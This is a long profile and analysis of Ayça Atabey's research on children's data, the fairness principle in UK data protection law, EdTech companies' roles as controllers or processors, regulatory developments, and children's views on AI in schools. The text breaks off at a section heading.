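# Ayça Atabey: lawyer and researcher on children's data, fairness and AI in schools

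## Training, posts and collaborators

Ayça Atabey is a lawyer and researcher at the University of Edinburgh. She studies children's personal data and what the schools and companies that collect it owe the children. She is best known as lead author, with Sylwander and Livingstone, of *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech* (2025), which checked five generative AI tools used in UK education against children's rights. The Scottish Government drew on the audit when it assessed how its guidance on AI in schools would affect children. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Better EdTech Futures*, the audit was one of only four pieces of evidence in that assessment.

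Much of her research concerns the word "fairly" in data protection law.

### The law she works with

Personal data are information relating to a person who can be identified from it, alone or combined with other information. A pupil's name is personal data, and so is a reading score stored under a pupil number if someone holds the list that matches numbers to names. The main British law on the use of such data is the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which kept most of the European Union's text after Brexit. Article 5(1)(a) requires anyone who uses personal data to do so lawfully, fairly and transparently. Lawyers call the second requirement the fairness principle. The regulation does not define it, so much of its meaning is open to argument.

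The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, wrote the Age Appropriate Design Code, a statutory code of 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use. In *(Un)fairness by design*, published in MediaLaws, Atabey and her co-authors present the fairness principle as the code's foundation and the standards as general legal duties turned into instructions for designers.

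Her other main source is the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member state except the United States has ratified. Article 3 makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration in decisions about children. In 2021 the UN committee that monitors the treaty published General comment No. 25, which explains how the Convention applies to the digital environment. The Convention places duties on states, not on companies such as those that sell maths apps. Data protection law applies to these companies directly, which helps to explain why Atabey so often uses it together with the Convention. The Age Appropriate Design Code combines the two, and its first standard is the best interests of the child.

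EdTech, short for education technology, covers digital products for teaching, learning or running schools. In the UK it remains "largely unregulated" beyond data protection law, according to 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights and the Digital Futures for Children Centre drives transformation in EdTech*. If that is right, a data protection lawyer has relevant expertise to bring to a debate about classrooms.

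### Durham, Istanbul and a law firm

Atabey went to school at L'Ecole de Galatasaray and the American Robert College of Istanbul, according to her University of Edinburgh profile from the second year of her doctorate. She then took an undergraduate law degree (LLB) at Durham University in England and a master's in information technology law at Istanbul Bilgi University. The profile gives no dates for any of these.

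Less is known about her time in legal practice. According to an author biography at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute on data and AI, she "worked as a lawyer in an international law firm". Neither that biography nor her Edinburgh and Bilgi profiles include the firm's name, the dates or the country where she qualified, so it is unclear whether she qualified in Turkey, England or somewhere else. Her later profiles also list professional certification in data privacy and its management, covering both the EU and the UK, but this is separate from admission to a bar.

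Her earliest recorded research post was at Bilgi's Information Technology Law Institute, where she was a full-time specialist research assistant. The institute's page gives her main subject as the collection of personal data by mobile operating systems under the GDPR, and also mentions an interest in consent, fairness, vulnerability and the protection of children. It lists her as already a doctoral student at Edinburgh, so the two positions overlapped. Fairness and children are recurring subjects in the publications that Edinburgh lists for 2024 and 2025, but none of them is about mobile operating systems.

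Alongside this, she worked for several years as a consultant to UN Women, the United Nations body for gender equality. She covered data protection, human rights and migration in Europe and Central Asia, with attention to how AI systems affect women. More recently, according to her fullest University of Edinburgh profile, she was an evaluation researcher at the agency's regional office and contributed to regional and corporate-level evaluations. This work has little to do with schools, but it fits the question she first brought to Edinburgh, about vulnerable people in general.

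### The doctorate

The working title of her thesis was "Fairness, vulnerability and AI-driven technologies", and the early profile describes a study of those subjects "from a gender perspective". By the time she finished, Edinburgh described her research more narrowly, as work between law, education and child-computer interaction (the study of how children use digital products and how to design for them), focused on fair and ethical uses of data in educational AI.

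Atabey's work had turned to children by the spring of 2023, when she was still a student. On 3 March that year she spoke at an Edinburgh event on children and design about what fairness and the child's best interests mean for the design of emotion AI, systems that try to detect people's feelings (University of Edinburgh, 2023). She drew on the Age Appropriate Design Code and on research from the Digital Futures Commission, where she also worked.

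Edinburgh's profiles do not include the final title of her thesis or the date of her degree. The university was calling her "Dr" by November 2025, when it congratulated her on a special mention in the My Data Is Mine Award. She received it for a paper that set out a version of fairness by design, her term for building fair treatment, children's expectations and their best interests into a product from the start. During her doctorate she was editor-in-chief of *SCRIPTed*, a journal on information technology, intellectual property and medical law.

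### The 5Rights Foundation and the LSE

Much of Atabey's best-known work comes out of a partnership between the 5Rights Foundation and the London School of Economics (LSE). 5Rights is a British charity that campaigns for children's rights in the design and regulation of digital products. Its founder and chair is Beeban Kidron, a filmmaker who sits in the House of Lords as a crossbencher (a member without a party). In 2020 the foundation launched the Digital Futures Commission, a research project with LSE. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Introducing the Digital Futures Commission* (2020) names Kidron and Sonia Livingstone as the commission's leaders, and Livingstone ran the research.

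Atabey joined the Digital Futures Commission as a research assistant and worked mainly on beneficial uses of education data. The commission's other two subjects were children's play in a digital world and guidance for designers of digital products. She and her colleagues wrote about who controls the data that schools and EdTech companies gather from pupils, and about criteria for certifying EdTech products.

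The Commission ended in 2023. Its successor is the Digital Futures for Children centre, a permanent joint research centre of the LSE and 5Rights, with Livingstone as director and Kidron as chair. LSE's *Launching Digital Futures for Children* (2023) dates the launch event to 21 November 2023 (5Rights' announcement gives 21 October, probably by mistake). The centre takes its goals from General comment No. 25. Atabey has worked for it as a consultant on AI regulation and AI in education, and the 2025 audit came out of that work.

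Three colleagues from this partnership recur in her publications. Livingstone, the most senior of them, is a professor of social psychology in the LSE's media and communications department. She has published 20 books and advised the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the European Commission and UNICEF, among others. She also founded EU Kids Online, a research network that covers 33 countries, according to REPHRAIN, a British research centre on privacy and online harm. Global Kids Online, which she later started with UNICEF, has involved more than 25,000 children in 15 countries. Kruakae Pothong, who was a researcher at 5Rights and a visiting research fellow at the LSE during the Commission's work, co-wrote most of Atabey's writing on school data. In LSE's *Safeguarding play*, Pothong says the Commission aimed to find out what must change for technologies to "embed child rights from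 the start". Kim Ringmar Sylwander, a researcher and project officer at the centre, joined Atabey and Livingstone for the 2025 audit. Sylwander researches gendered and sexual harm to children online.

5Rights paid for the Commission, with support in kind from the LSE and a contribution from LEGO in 2020/21, and it also funds the centre. This means a campaigning organisation funds research that it then uses in its campaigns. Nobody involved hides this. 5Rights Foundation's *New 5Rights-LSE Research Centre to Shape Digital Futures for Children* reports that, at the centre's launch, Livingstone presented the combination of LSE research and 5Rights advocacy as the purpose of the arrangement. Many of the findings concern contracts, privacy policies and product behaviour that a sceptic can check, and the funding is no reason to dismiss the findings, but it does justify closer scrutiny of choices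 that are harder to check from outside, such as which products the researchers picked and which risks they stressed.

### The Turing Institute report

In 2022 Atabey won an award from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, under its enrichment scheme for doctoral students. Through the award, she worked with the institute's team on children's rights and AI. Her projects there included studies with the Council of Europe that mapped the legal frameworks on the subject.

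One result was the November 2023 report *AI, Children's Rights, & Wellbeing* (Mahomed, Aitken and colleagues, 2023), with Atabey as the third of five authors. It examines how much attention children receive in international documents on AI and data. The team drew its themes from the Convention, desk research and a review of more than 30 frameworks, a term they applied broadly to binding rules, policy guidance and even a manifesto. For close analysis, they kept only English-language documents that transnational organisations had published between January 2018 and June 2023. Of the 13 that remained, five came from UNICEF or its research office, and the rest from bodies such as UNESCO, the OECD, the African Union and the World Economic Forum.

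The team then marked up each document by theme, using the analysis software NVivo, and recorded the percentage of the document each theme covered. The three main themes were children's rights, children's wellbeing, and child-centred recommendations. In a finer analysis, the team looked for four groups of rights under the Convention: non-discrimination, best interests, the child's own views, and protection from exploitation.

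All 13 documents mentioned children's rights, but fewer than half had a strong focus on them, which the team defined as coverage above 50 per cent. Fewer than half mentioned a child rights impact assessment, which examines how a product or policy will affect children's rights. Atabey has since called for such assessments to be mandatory for AI in education. Mahomed and colleagues also noticed that the documents gave governments plenty of advice on regulating others but little on the harm that governments do themselves. An African Union concept note was an exception, as it warned member states about "unethical surveillance" and internet shutdowns. Most of the documents discussed the risks of technology more than its benefits, although children tend to be enthusiastic about it.

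The 50 per cent line deserves some caution because coverage measures how much of a text concerns children's rights and does not measure how strong the commitments are. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is about people of all ages, so it was unlikely to devote half its length to children, yet a short clause in a document of that kind could matter more than a whole manifesto. The finding is probably best read as being about emphasis. Mahomed and colleagues point out that most of the organisations have their headquarters in Europe or North America, and they suggest a similar study of other regions.

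One of the 13 documents was a report on consultations with children by the 5Rights Foundation and Western Sydney University, which the team singled out for its heavy focus on rights. Atabey had been working for 5Rights' own research project during her doctorate. The main result does not depend on this overlap, since removing a document with high coverage could only lower the share of strong documents.

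### Working with children in Edinburgh

Atabey's next two projects put her in a position to ask children what they think, which a study of documents cannot show. In February 2024 the University of Edinburgh announced a project on generative AI in secondary schools, one of ten scoping projects in a programme called Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID). The Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funder, pays for the £15.9 million programme, which runs from 2022 to 2028. Judy Robertson, Edinburgh's professor of digital learning, led the schools project with colleagues there and at the University of East Anglia. Atabey was a research and innovation associate on the project. According to the university's *Towards embedding responsible AI in the school system*, its aims included making recommendations for policymakers, teachers and developers based on what young people consider important.

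Her current Edinburgh post is on Grasping Data, a project with much younger children. Andrew Manches, professor of children and technology, leads the project, and Atabey is researcher co-lead, responsible for data protection and data ethics. The University of Edinburgh's *New project* set out a plan to work in schools with 270 children aged 3 to 8, who would build physical models of their personal data. The idea is that children who can hold a representation of their data may better understand what that data is and feel more entitled to a say in its use. Partners include Edinburgh Zoo and Glasgow Science Centre. The university records about £1.25 million in funding from the Medical Research Council, in two parts, and an end date of 31 December 2026.

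Her closest collaborator at Edinburgh appears to be Cara Wilson, a lecturer in children and technology. Wilson co-authored all five 2024 and 2025 works on Atabey's University of Edinburgh publication list, including the 2025 paper in which they asked children in different countries about fairness. Public research councils fund both BRAID and Grasping Data, so Atabey's Edinburgh work, unlike her 5Rights work, does not depend on a campaigning charity.

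### The move to Newcastle

In a 2026 author note, Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone give Atabey's affiliations as Edinburgh and the LSE centre and describe her as "an incoming lecturer (assistant professor) in IT/Data law at Newcastle University". This would be her first permanent-track teaching post on the public record, but there is no confirmation yet that she has started. The University of Edinburgh still listed her as a post-doctoral research associate in May 2026, and Newcastle Law School's staff list did not include her in August 2026. Both lists are compatible with a start in autumn 2026, or in early 2027 once Grasping Data has ended.

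## Who is responsible for the data that schools collect

State schools send the government a census of their pupils every term. They also pass pupils' data to the companies whose apps the pupils use in class. Atabey was third of four authors on *Who controls children's education data?* (Day, Pothong and colleagues, 2022), an article comparing the rules for these two flows, which appeared online in December 2022. She and her co-authors call it paradoxical that the authorities police the census data more systematically than the data companies hold. Census data serve public purposes and are mostly de-identified (stripped of names and other details that point to a person) before anyone outside government sees them, while companies hold data that identify individual children and use them partly for profit.

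The lead author, Emma Day, is a human rights lawyer, and the article reworks a report she had written for the Digital Futures Commission. *Crucial steps needed for child rights-respecting data governance for children's learning*, by Pothong and Livingstone, summarises that report as finding the division of responsibility between schools and EdTech companies unclear and suggesting a code of practice for EdTech. The team read laws and policy papers and interviewed 36 experts. These were governors, head teachers, data protection officers, union staff, academics and people from charities and campaign groups. The list does not include EdTech companies, which affects how much the interviews can show about what companies do. The team also held a roundtable of 26 stakeholders on the benefits and harms of using education data, and Atabey co-wrote the 2021 report of that meeting with Livingstone and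 Pothong.

### Two sets of rules

Census returns go into the National Pupil Database, which the Department for Education (DfE) runs. It holds each pupil's name, address, ethnicity, special educational needs, exclusions and contact with social services, among other things. Outsiders who want an extract must apply, usually to a DfE panel. Since about 2018 the DfE has said that it follows the Five Safes, a framework that the Office for National Statistics devised in 2003 for research on confidential data. Applicants must show that the people are trustworthy (by a criminal record check, for instance), the project is appropriate, the setting is secure, the results will identify nobody, and the data are de-identified. In the framework's original form, researchers work inside a system that the data owner controls and take away only results.

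An EdTech company can collect data as pupils work once it signs a contract with their school, without needing a panel's approval. Under general data protection law, the company must use the data fairly and for stated purposes, collect no more than it needs, and delete what it no longer needs. But it mostly interprets these duties for itself. When Day and colleagues wrote, the ICO had used its compulsory audit power on the DfE but never on a school or an EdTech company.

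The DfE's own practice was looser than the framework. From July 2012 to September 2017 it recorded 481 external data shares, including duplicates, and 82 of them were with commercial bodies. The proportion going to commercial bodies did not fall after the DfE adopted the Five Safes. In six later records, covering May 2018 to June 2021, the team counted 467 shares without duplicates, of which 117, a quarter, went to commercial bodies. Eighty-four of these drew on the National Pupil Database, and 18 of the 84 included names, addresses, pupil numbers or similar identifiers. The DfE sent 16 of those 18 directly to the recipient, so the data left the secure setting. Some of the purposes were respectable. King's College London, for example, had commissioned the consultancy Kantar to recruit young people for a long-running survey, and Kantar needed to know whom to contact.

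In a worse case, the ICO reprimanded the DfE in November 2022 because betting companies had used another of its databases, of learners' records, to check customers' ages. Day and colleagues also report this case, which makes their description of the public regime as effective, with "some problematic exceptions", seem generous. Their comparison with EdTech probably still holds. The DfE publishes its data shares, so outsiders can count them, but the team offers no such count for EdTech. They therefore measured the DfE's sharing but relied on interviews, legal analysis and other people's research for EdTech.

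### One app, two roles

Data protection law gives the heavier duties to the data controller, who decides why and how personal data are used. A data processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Both can be liable for misuse, but the controller's liability is greater.

Suppose a secondary school adopts a maths homework app to set exercises and see marks. Pupils log in, and the app records their answers, how long they took and which device they used. For this use of the data, the school is the controller and the app company is its processor. Because teaching maths is part of its job, the school can usually rely on "public task", the legal ground for work that a public body has to do.

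Then the company, without being asked by the school, uses the same answers to develop a grade-prediction feature that it hopes to sell elsewhere. Under the ICO's *The Children's code and education technologies (edtech)*, guidance for providers from May 2023, the company is now the controller for that second use, whatever the contract calls it. It needs its own legal ground, which is unlikely to be public task, and it has to explain the use to pupils and assess the risks to them. A company can therefore be both processor and controller for the same app, so responsibility for misuse has to be decided separately for each use. The school is responsible if a teacher exports the marks and posts them on a public page, while the company is responsible if it sells profiles that it built from the answers.

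All this works only if somebody notices the second use. If the contract describes the company as a processor and both sides believe it, the company sees no reason to assess the risk and the school does not know there is one. A school can read the contract and the privacy notice, but it cannot see what happens on the company's servers, and Day and colleagues point out that even lawyers can find it hard to understand how these services work. The law provides for a data protection impact assessment, a written examination of risks before the processing starts, but the team learned at the roundtable that schools often rely on wording drafted by the provider. Optional extras add to the confusion. A geography teacher who opens Google Maps alongside Google Classroom has moved the class, perhaps without noticing, from a service that Google provides for the school to one that Google runs for itself.

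### The case for leaving it with schools

One objection is that schools should hold this responsibility because they choose the tools, know their pupils, and can refuse to buy. A company that follows instructions should not have to answer for a school's bad instructions, and a school that could pass every failure on to its supplier would have less reason to choose carefully. The ICO once leaned this way. In its older *FAQs for education technologies (edtech) and schools*, it told schools to work out who was the controller and to make sure that contracts did not label a controller as a processor. Being strict also has a drawback, since education authorities need data to see which pupils are falling behind and where to send money, and a product that adapts to a pupil has to record how the pupil is doing.

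Day and colleagues accept most of the benefits, but are cautious about their size. They cite a review by the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests teaching methods, which estimated that classroom technology adds two to three months of learning on average, though the evidence was very uneven. But the planning benefits come mainly from the census, which is already under closer control, so they are a poor reason to control companies less strictly. A company can adapt exercises to a pupil while acting as the school's processor, and neither benefit requires it to reuse the pupil's answers for its own products.

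The argument that schools are responsible because they chose to sign these contracts is harder to dismiss. Nothing in the article shows that a determined school could not have got better terms. But the interviews do support the claim that few schools have the staff or legal knowledge to try, especially against a multinational. Each school would have to negotiate separately over standard terms that thousands of others have accepted. On this evidence, it seems to me fair for schools to answer for what they choose and instruct, and for companies to answer for what they decide themselves. The law already divides responsibility roughly this way, but the complaint is that nobody enforces it.

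The team recommended that the DfE work with the ICO to set standards for EdTech, possibly with certification, and to give schools the legal and technical guidance they need to buy it. They wanted the ICO to use its compulsory audit powers across the sector and to develop standard contract clauses with the DfE. They also wanted companies to publish their risk assessments and follow the Age Appropriate Design Code even where it does not strictly bind them.

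### Clearer guidance, and what the audits found

It was disputed whether the Code bound them. The Code covers "information society services", which are roughly paid online services that a user individually requests. In 2021 the ICO said that a product supplied through a school, solely on the school's instructions, fell outside the Code. Day and colleagues disagreed, arguing that a chair-maker does not become a public service because schools buy its chairs for children. In a letter to the ICO, the Digital Futures Commission (2023) proposed that the Code should apply if pupils must create an account or log in, because they have then requested the service.

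In its May 2023 guidance, the ICO asked who controls the data instead of adopting that test. The Code applies to a school product if its provider influences why and how children's data are used, for example by using them for marketing or product development. It does not apply if the provider acts only on the school's instructions, even if every pupil uses the product. In *A step towards clarity*, Atabey, Hooper and colleagues still welcomed the guidance, mainly because a company could no longer determine its role through the wording of a contract. They remained worried about biometrics, new uses of AI, weak limits on the reuse of data, and the lack of any standard for what counts as a public task of education. They also repeated the Commission's call for EdTech certification, now with ten criteria.

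The ICO's own audits soon showed that the guidance had not solved the problem of checking. *Edtech examined*, which the ICO published on 24 June 2026, covers its audits of 28 providers during 2024 and 2025, after the guidance came out. Most of the providers considered themselves processors, but according to Leiu's *ICO spotlight on Edtech*, a law firm's summary, almost 70 per cent were acting as controllers for at least some of what they did. About 70 per cent had contracts with schools that were too vague or lacked required terms. Over 40 per cent had done no impact assessment, often because they wrongly thought they were only processors. One provider had sold anonymised pupil profiles to education researchers.

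In a 2022 article, the team's central claim about companies was that most EdTech firms called themselves processors while acting as controllers, and it supported this with one example, Google. The ICO examined 28 firms and found the same pattern in about 19, which is much better evidence for the claim than the article contained.

The ICO's findings have limits. The audits were voluntary, and the ICO reported no evidence of actual harm to children, as Government Technology's *ICO warns edtech providers over data protection* notes. The British Educational Suppliers Association, the industry body, told Schools Week in *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools* that the ICO had found much good practice among a "relatively small number of providers". The ICO audited 28 providers, while the DfE estimates that England has up to 1,200 EdTech businesses. But the audited suppliers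 of management information systems (the software that holds a school's pupil records) serve over 85 per cent of UK schools, according to the providers' own estimates, which DIGIT reports. The audited firms also accepted 98 per cent of the ICO's 596 recommendations, which suggests that they did not seriously contest the findings.

The ICO did not name the companies, so a head teacher choosing a homework app in autumn 2026 had little more information than one in 2022. Jen Persson, who runs the campaign group Defend Digital Me, told Schools Week that schools would be "none the wiser" about which products had broken the law.

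### The new Act and the unfinished codes

Section 81 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amends the UK GDPR's rules on data protection by design. It has been in force since 5 February 2026, according to *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a timetable by the law firm Magrath. Providers of online services that children are likely to use must now consider how best to protect and support them, and take into account that children may be less aware of risks and of their rights and that their needs differ with age. Ashfords' *Key changes under the Data (Use and Access) Act* sets out these three "higher protection matters". The duty helps most where a company is a controller, so the dispute over whether a company is one probably continues.

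Other parts of the Act may weaken protections for children. It broadens the definition of scientific research, lets organisations reuse data in more circumstances, and adds purposes for which a company no longer has to weigh its interests against the child's. The 5Rights Foundation warned in *New UK data law* that these changes could weaken the Age Appropriate Design Code, which is based on the law they amend. The ICO is due to review the Code for this reason. It updated its general guidance on children's data on 15 May 2026, but according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, it had not revised the Code itself by then, and any revision has to go before Parliament.

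The code of practice for EdTech, which Day had proposed before the article, is further from completion. Ministers promised one while the Act was going through the House of Lords but did not write it into the bill. Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, told the House in January 2025 that this made her nervous, according to Hansard (2025), the official record. After the audits, the ICO confirmed that a statutory code was coming and that the findings would inform it. As late as 3 November 2026, the education minister Paul Waugh said that the government was working on a code, according to Tes' *Danger of edtech 'Wild West' for schools, warns minister* (2026). A separate code, on AI and automated decisions, has got further. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write it and to cover children's data, as Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement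 into force* reports. The regulator has had a disrupted year. The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, resigned in June 2026, and a board is replacing the single commissioner, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point*.

Certification has moved faster than the EdTech code. The government had earlier rejected EdTech standards in a schools bill and offered only to "consider consulting" on a scheme for generative AI tools, as the 5Rights Foundation complained in *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*. In November 2026 the DfE consulted on a scheme that it would run itself for AI and other EdTech products in England. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, traces the proposal to the ICO's audits and reports that companies could be legally required to take part if few join. The consultation was still open on 25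 November, when the DfE updated its guidance for schools, *Data protection in schools* (2023).

The proposed certificate mainly covers product safety, including the risk of "emotional or developmental harm", a phrase that Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) quotes from the consultation. If the certificate also covered what a company does with pupils' answers after the homework is marked, a school could look up a product by name instead of relying on the supplier's assurances.

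## Fairness as a duty to design well

A homework-app company could tell a school exactly what it does with pupils' answers, have a legal ground for all of it, and still treat the pupils unfairly. Much of Atabey's legal writing defends that claim. It also defends a bolder one, that a company treats children fairly only if it designs its product to serve them. The argument runs like this:

1. The law requires companies to process personal data fairly, as well as lawfully and transparently.
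2. People usually read this as a ban on unfair conduct, such as discrimination or deception.
3. A service can have a legal ground and a clear privacy notice and still use children's data in ways they would not reasonably expect.
4. Fairness must therefore also require design that serves the child's best interests.
5. The Age Appropriate Design Code turns this requirement into standards that someone can check.

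### How the argument developed

Atabey had developed most of this view by March 2022. In *Innovating in children’s best interests for a ‘fair’ digital world*, Atabey (2022) argued that commercial exploitation, or a use of data that children would not expect, breaches the fairness principle even if it discriminates against nobody. This is a broader idea of fairness than in most discussions of fair AI, where people mostly mean AI that does not discriminate. A clear privacy notice does not cure the breach, because the principles in Article 5 apply cumulatively and a company that breaks one of them has broken the law even if it complies with the others.

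That September, *Fairness by design* (Atabey, 2022) focused on children's expectations. Atabey took her test for fairness from the ICO, which describes it as handling people's data "in ways they would reasonably expect". Designers therefore have to find out what children expect, and to ask more than one group, because different children expect different things. She linked this to the legal duty of data protection by design, which requires companies to build the data protection principles, including fairness, into their products.

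*Fairness by design* (Atabey, 2024), an article with the same main title, extended the argument to consumer law, competition law and AI regulation, which also use the word "fairness". Atabey wrote that fairness is "more than mitigating unfairness and avoiding harms". She took her definition of fairness by design from the Digital Futures Commission's glossary, under which designers must also balance children's rights and interests and give them control over their data. The glossary explicitly goes "beyond data protection laws", so it is hard to use as a guide to what those laws require.

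In their 2026 article in MediaLaws, Atabey and her co-authors return to Article 5(1)(a). They contrast a negative reading of fairness, which forbids discriminatory, exploitative, misleading or harmful uses of data, with a positive reading, which calls for design that supports children's rights. They add that a pupil can hardly refuse to use a chatbot when a teacher sets homework on it, so the usual defence that the user chose the service is much weaker. They want companies and schools to show that the processing is necessary and proportionate, and that it also serves children's best interests, including their educational interests.

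Suppose a maths-app company builds a grade predictor from pupils' homework. It has a legal ground for doing so, explains its plan in words a 12-year-old can follow, discriminates against nobody and sells no profiles. It has probably done enough under the negative reading of fairness, but under the positive reading it must also show that the predictor benefits the pupils whose answers went into it.

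If a lawful and well-explained use can still be unfair, then fairness is a separate requirement, but this doesn't show that it is a positive duty to act in children's interests. A ban on surprising or exploiting children would explain the same cases. Data protection by design doesn't establish the positive duty either, because it requires companies to build fairness in without specifying what fairness is. The duty's content has to come from the best interests principle, which applies to companies mainly through the Code.

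The Code's best interests standard is broad, but several others are much more concrete. Companies must set privacy to high and turn profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to, and they must not nudge children into giving up unnecessary data. Anyone can check much of this by opening an account and looking, as Atabey and her colleagues later did with five AI tools.

### AI that infers pupils' feelings

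Atabey applies the principle most sharply to emotional AI, which infers what people feel from signals such as their faces or voices. In a classroom, it might score how bored or anxious each pupil looks. *The Fairness Principle* (2023), which she co-wrote for the *Global Privacy Law Review*, examines how such systems affect four of children's rights: freedom of thought, non-discrimination, privacy and data protection. It concludes that using emotional AI in education contradicts the principle of fairness, which it calls "underutilized".

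A pupil who frowns while working on fractions does not expect the frown to be recorded. A notice on the classroom wall would tell pupils about the system, but they could avoid it only by controlling their faces all day. The freedom of thought argument is also stronger here than it would be against a homework app, which records only what a pupil chooses to type.

The conclusion is very broad, though, for a principle that depends so much on context. Her own definition of fairness by design calls for balancing children's rights and interests, and the balance can differ from case to case. A system that helps a carer notice distress in a pupil who cannot speak seems very different from one that ranks pupils by attentiveness. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons.

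Her March 2023 talk on emotional AI is also in some tension with this. According to the University of Edinburgh, she called on decision-makers to listen to children's expectations, vulnerabilities and needs before deciding anything about emotional AI in schools. If fairness depends on what children expect, their answers ought to be able to change the verdict. A verdict that the technology is unfair whatever they answer must rest on something else, presumably their best interests or their freedom of thought.

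The article called for urgent attention from UK policymakers and regulators at a time when the UK had no specific ban. The EU's ban is an explicit rule, so regulators don't have to prove unfairness one school at a time. The fairness principle therefore seems most useful for products that no explicit rule covers yet.

### Asking the children

Applying a test based on children's expectations requires finding out what children expect. In *Fairness by Design*, Atabey, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked children from different cultures about fair data processing in education. The other two authors, Lachlan Urquhart and Burkhard Schafer, are legal scholars at Edinburgh, but the paper appeared at CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction, where most of the audience designs or studies products. Atabey had already helped run two full-day workshops there, in 2023 and 2024. In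 *Child-Centered AI*, Wang, Atabey and Sun draw on those workshops to argue that researchers who design with children know things about children's needs that policy documents usually miss.

*Towards child-centred AI in children's learning futures* (2025), a study led by Cara Wilson, describes workshops with 14 much younger children, aged 3 to 10, and their families in the UK. The researchers asked the children to design AI for an invented client, SmartSchool, which wanted to make learning better and more playful in the year 2123. The study produced stories and design ideas led by the children, and a toolkit other researchers can use to run similar sessions. Because the setting was a century away, the children did not need to know how present-day AI works. The distant setting also makes the results evidence of what children value, and only indirectly of what they expect from the apps they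 use now.

The BRAID project worked with teenagers, and its findings are more directly relevant to the legal argument. *Imaginaries of responsible Generative AI in secondary education*, by Ross, Priyadharshini and five others, including Atabey, reports on 22 young people aged 13 to 18. They came from a secondary school in Edinburgh, another in Norfolk and an Edinburgh school for pupils with additional needs. The team ran 16 workshops of about 90 minutes over a month in 2024. Participants drew maps of the technology they used, made collages, tried out tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot, and painted protest placards for an imagined future. The researchers chose these methods partly because pupils at school tend to give answers that schools approve of.

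The young people distrusted technology companies. Some in Edinburgh imagined an AI company selling their data to "sneaky" firms for surveillance and advertising. Others wanted to see how an AI system reached its answer before they trusted it. The young people were much less suspicious of schools. Most assumed that any AI a school allowed would already be safe, and nobody brought up the data that schools themselves collect. One participant in Norfolk said that AI made safe for schoolchildren was fine, and distinguished it from the "sort of different AI" that people use maliciously.

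This helps Atabey's case more than the chapter points out. If pupils expect school AI to be safer than other AI, then a company that tracks them through a school product violates an expectation that the school encouraged by adopting the product. But pupils who learned how EdTech companies handle data would presumably come to expect less, and if fairness depended only on what pupils expect, the same tracking would then become fairer. To avoid this, "reasonably" has to refer to what children are entitled to expect, which a survey of children cannot settle alone. Atabey's appeal to best interests is useful here because it sets a minimum standard that does not drop when children become cynical.

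Ross and colleagues worry about the cynicism too. Pupils have little power to withdraw consent to technology at school, so teaching them to criticise it may make them aware of a problem they can do nothing about. The team, several of whom design with children for a living, admit to doubting whether researchers can responsibly expect young people to take on this criticism at present.

Small studies like these can show that a view exists and what reasons children give for it. They can also turn up something the researchers did not expect, such as the trust in school. But they cannot show how common a view is. Even if the 22 had been a random sample of British teenagers and all of them had trusted school AI, up to about 13 per cent of teenagers could still have distrusted it, at the 95 per cent confidence level. They were not a random sample, and pupils from the same school influence each other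 in a group discussion. Ross and colleagues call the views "indicative rather than fully representative", and the chapter leaves the work of the participants who do not speak for later publications. SmartSchool's 14 children were spread over seven years of age, so even a comparison between younger and older ones would involve only a few of each.

A regulator could still use such work. To decide whether pupils would reasonably expect their homework answers to be used to train a new product, it would want a large survey with a plain question. Workshops are a good way to learn what to ask and how to word it.

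### Is the term too vague to enforce?

Atabey concedes part of this objection in the 2024 article, which calls fairness potentially "confusing, subjective, and abstract" and hard to translate into practice. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) describes a further difficulty with AI. It separates fairness to individuals from fairness between groups and cites work from 2016 which holds that the two are effectively impossible to reconcile. A grade predictor might give the same forecast to any two pupils with the same marks, but still forecast lower grades for one ethnic group because its members have had worse teaching. In March 2022 Atabey suggested the Code as a guide to such trade-offs, but the Code has no method for choosing between statistical definitions of fairness.

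Her reply is that regulators do enforce the principle, and her example is TikTok. In September 2023 the Irish regulator fined the company 345 million euros over its handling of children's data. One of the breaches was of fairness, because pop-up messages steered users aged 13 to 17 towards public accounts and public posts. Atabey describes this as the first use of fairness as a separate ground against a company for unfair design affecting children. (Decisions against Facebook and Instagram earlier that year had also included breaches of fairness, but they were not about children.)

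The case shows that fairness can be enforced as a ban. It offers less support for reading fairness as a duty to design well, since steering teenagers towards less privacy is unfair on any account. It also gives the sceptic some support, because two competent authorities disagreed about the same pop-ups. The Irish regulator included no finding of unfairness in its draft, and added one only after a German authority objected and the European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between national regulators, instructed it to.

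The Code is a better answer where it makes fairness concrete. A company's lawyer can find out in an afternoon whether profiling is off by default. But whether a grade predictor is in a child's best interests is about as open a question as whether it is fair, so the part Atabey wants to add is vague too. The most practical solution may be the child rights impact assessment, which she took up in 2022. A regulator that cannot easily say what is best for children can at least check whether a company had reasons for its choices and wrote them down.

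### Who decides what is best for a child?

Adults wrote the Convention and the Code, and adults run the companies that apply them, so "best interests" can be used to justify whatever adults already wanted. In a September 2022 post, Atabey quotes Livingstone on the idea's "complex and at-times contested history" and responds that treating children fairly requires listening to them. Article 12 of the Convention supports her position by giving children a right to be heard on matters that affect them.

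Researchers can also ask children about the principle itself. *Children's perspectives on their best interests and AI* (Özkul and Vosloo, 2025) reports that UNICEF consulted children aged 10 to 17 in seven countries, from Sierra Leone to Spain, about their best interests in the digital environment. AI came up in all seven countries, although the research did not specifically focus on it.

Listening to children does not settle what to do when they disagree with adults. In the BRAID workshops, young people were annoyed when AI tools refused to answer sensitive questions, and some called it censorship. Many parents and designers would call the same refusals protection. Atabey's definition requires both children's agency and their best interests but gives no rule for choosing between them. Under the Convention, adults should give a child's views due weight according to age and maturity, which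 leaves the decision with adults. The objection is therefore partly valid, but it applies at least as strongly to the negative reading, under which adults also decide what counts as harm and have less reason to ask children.

### How far does the text of the law go?

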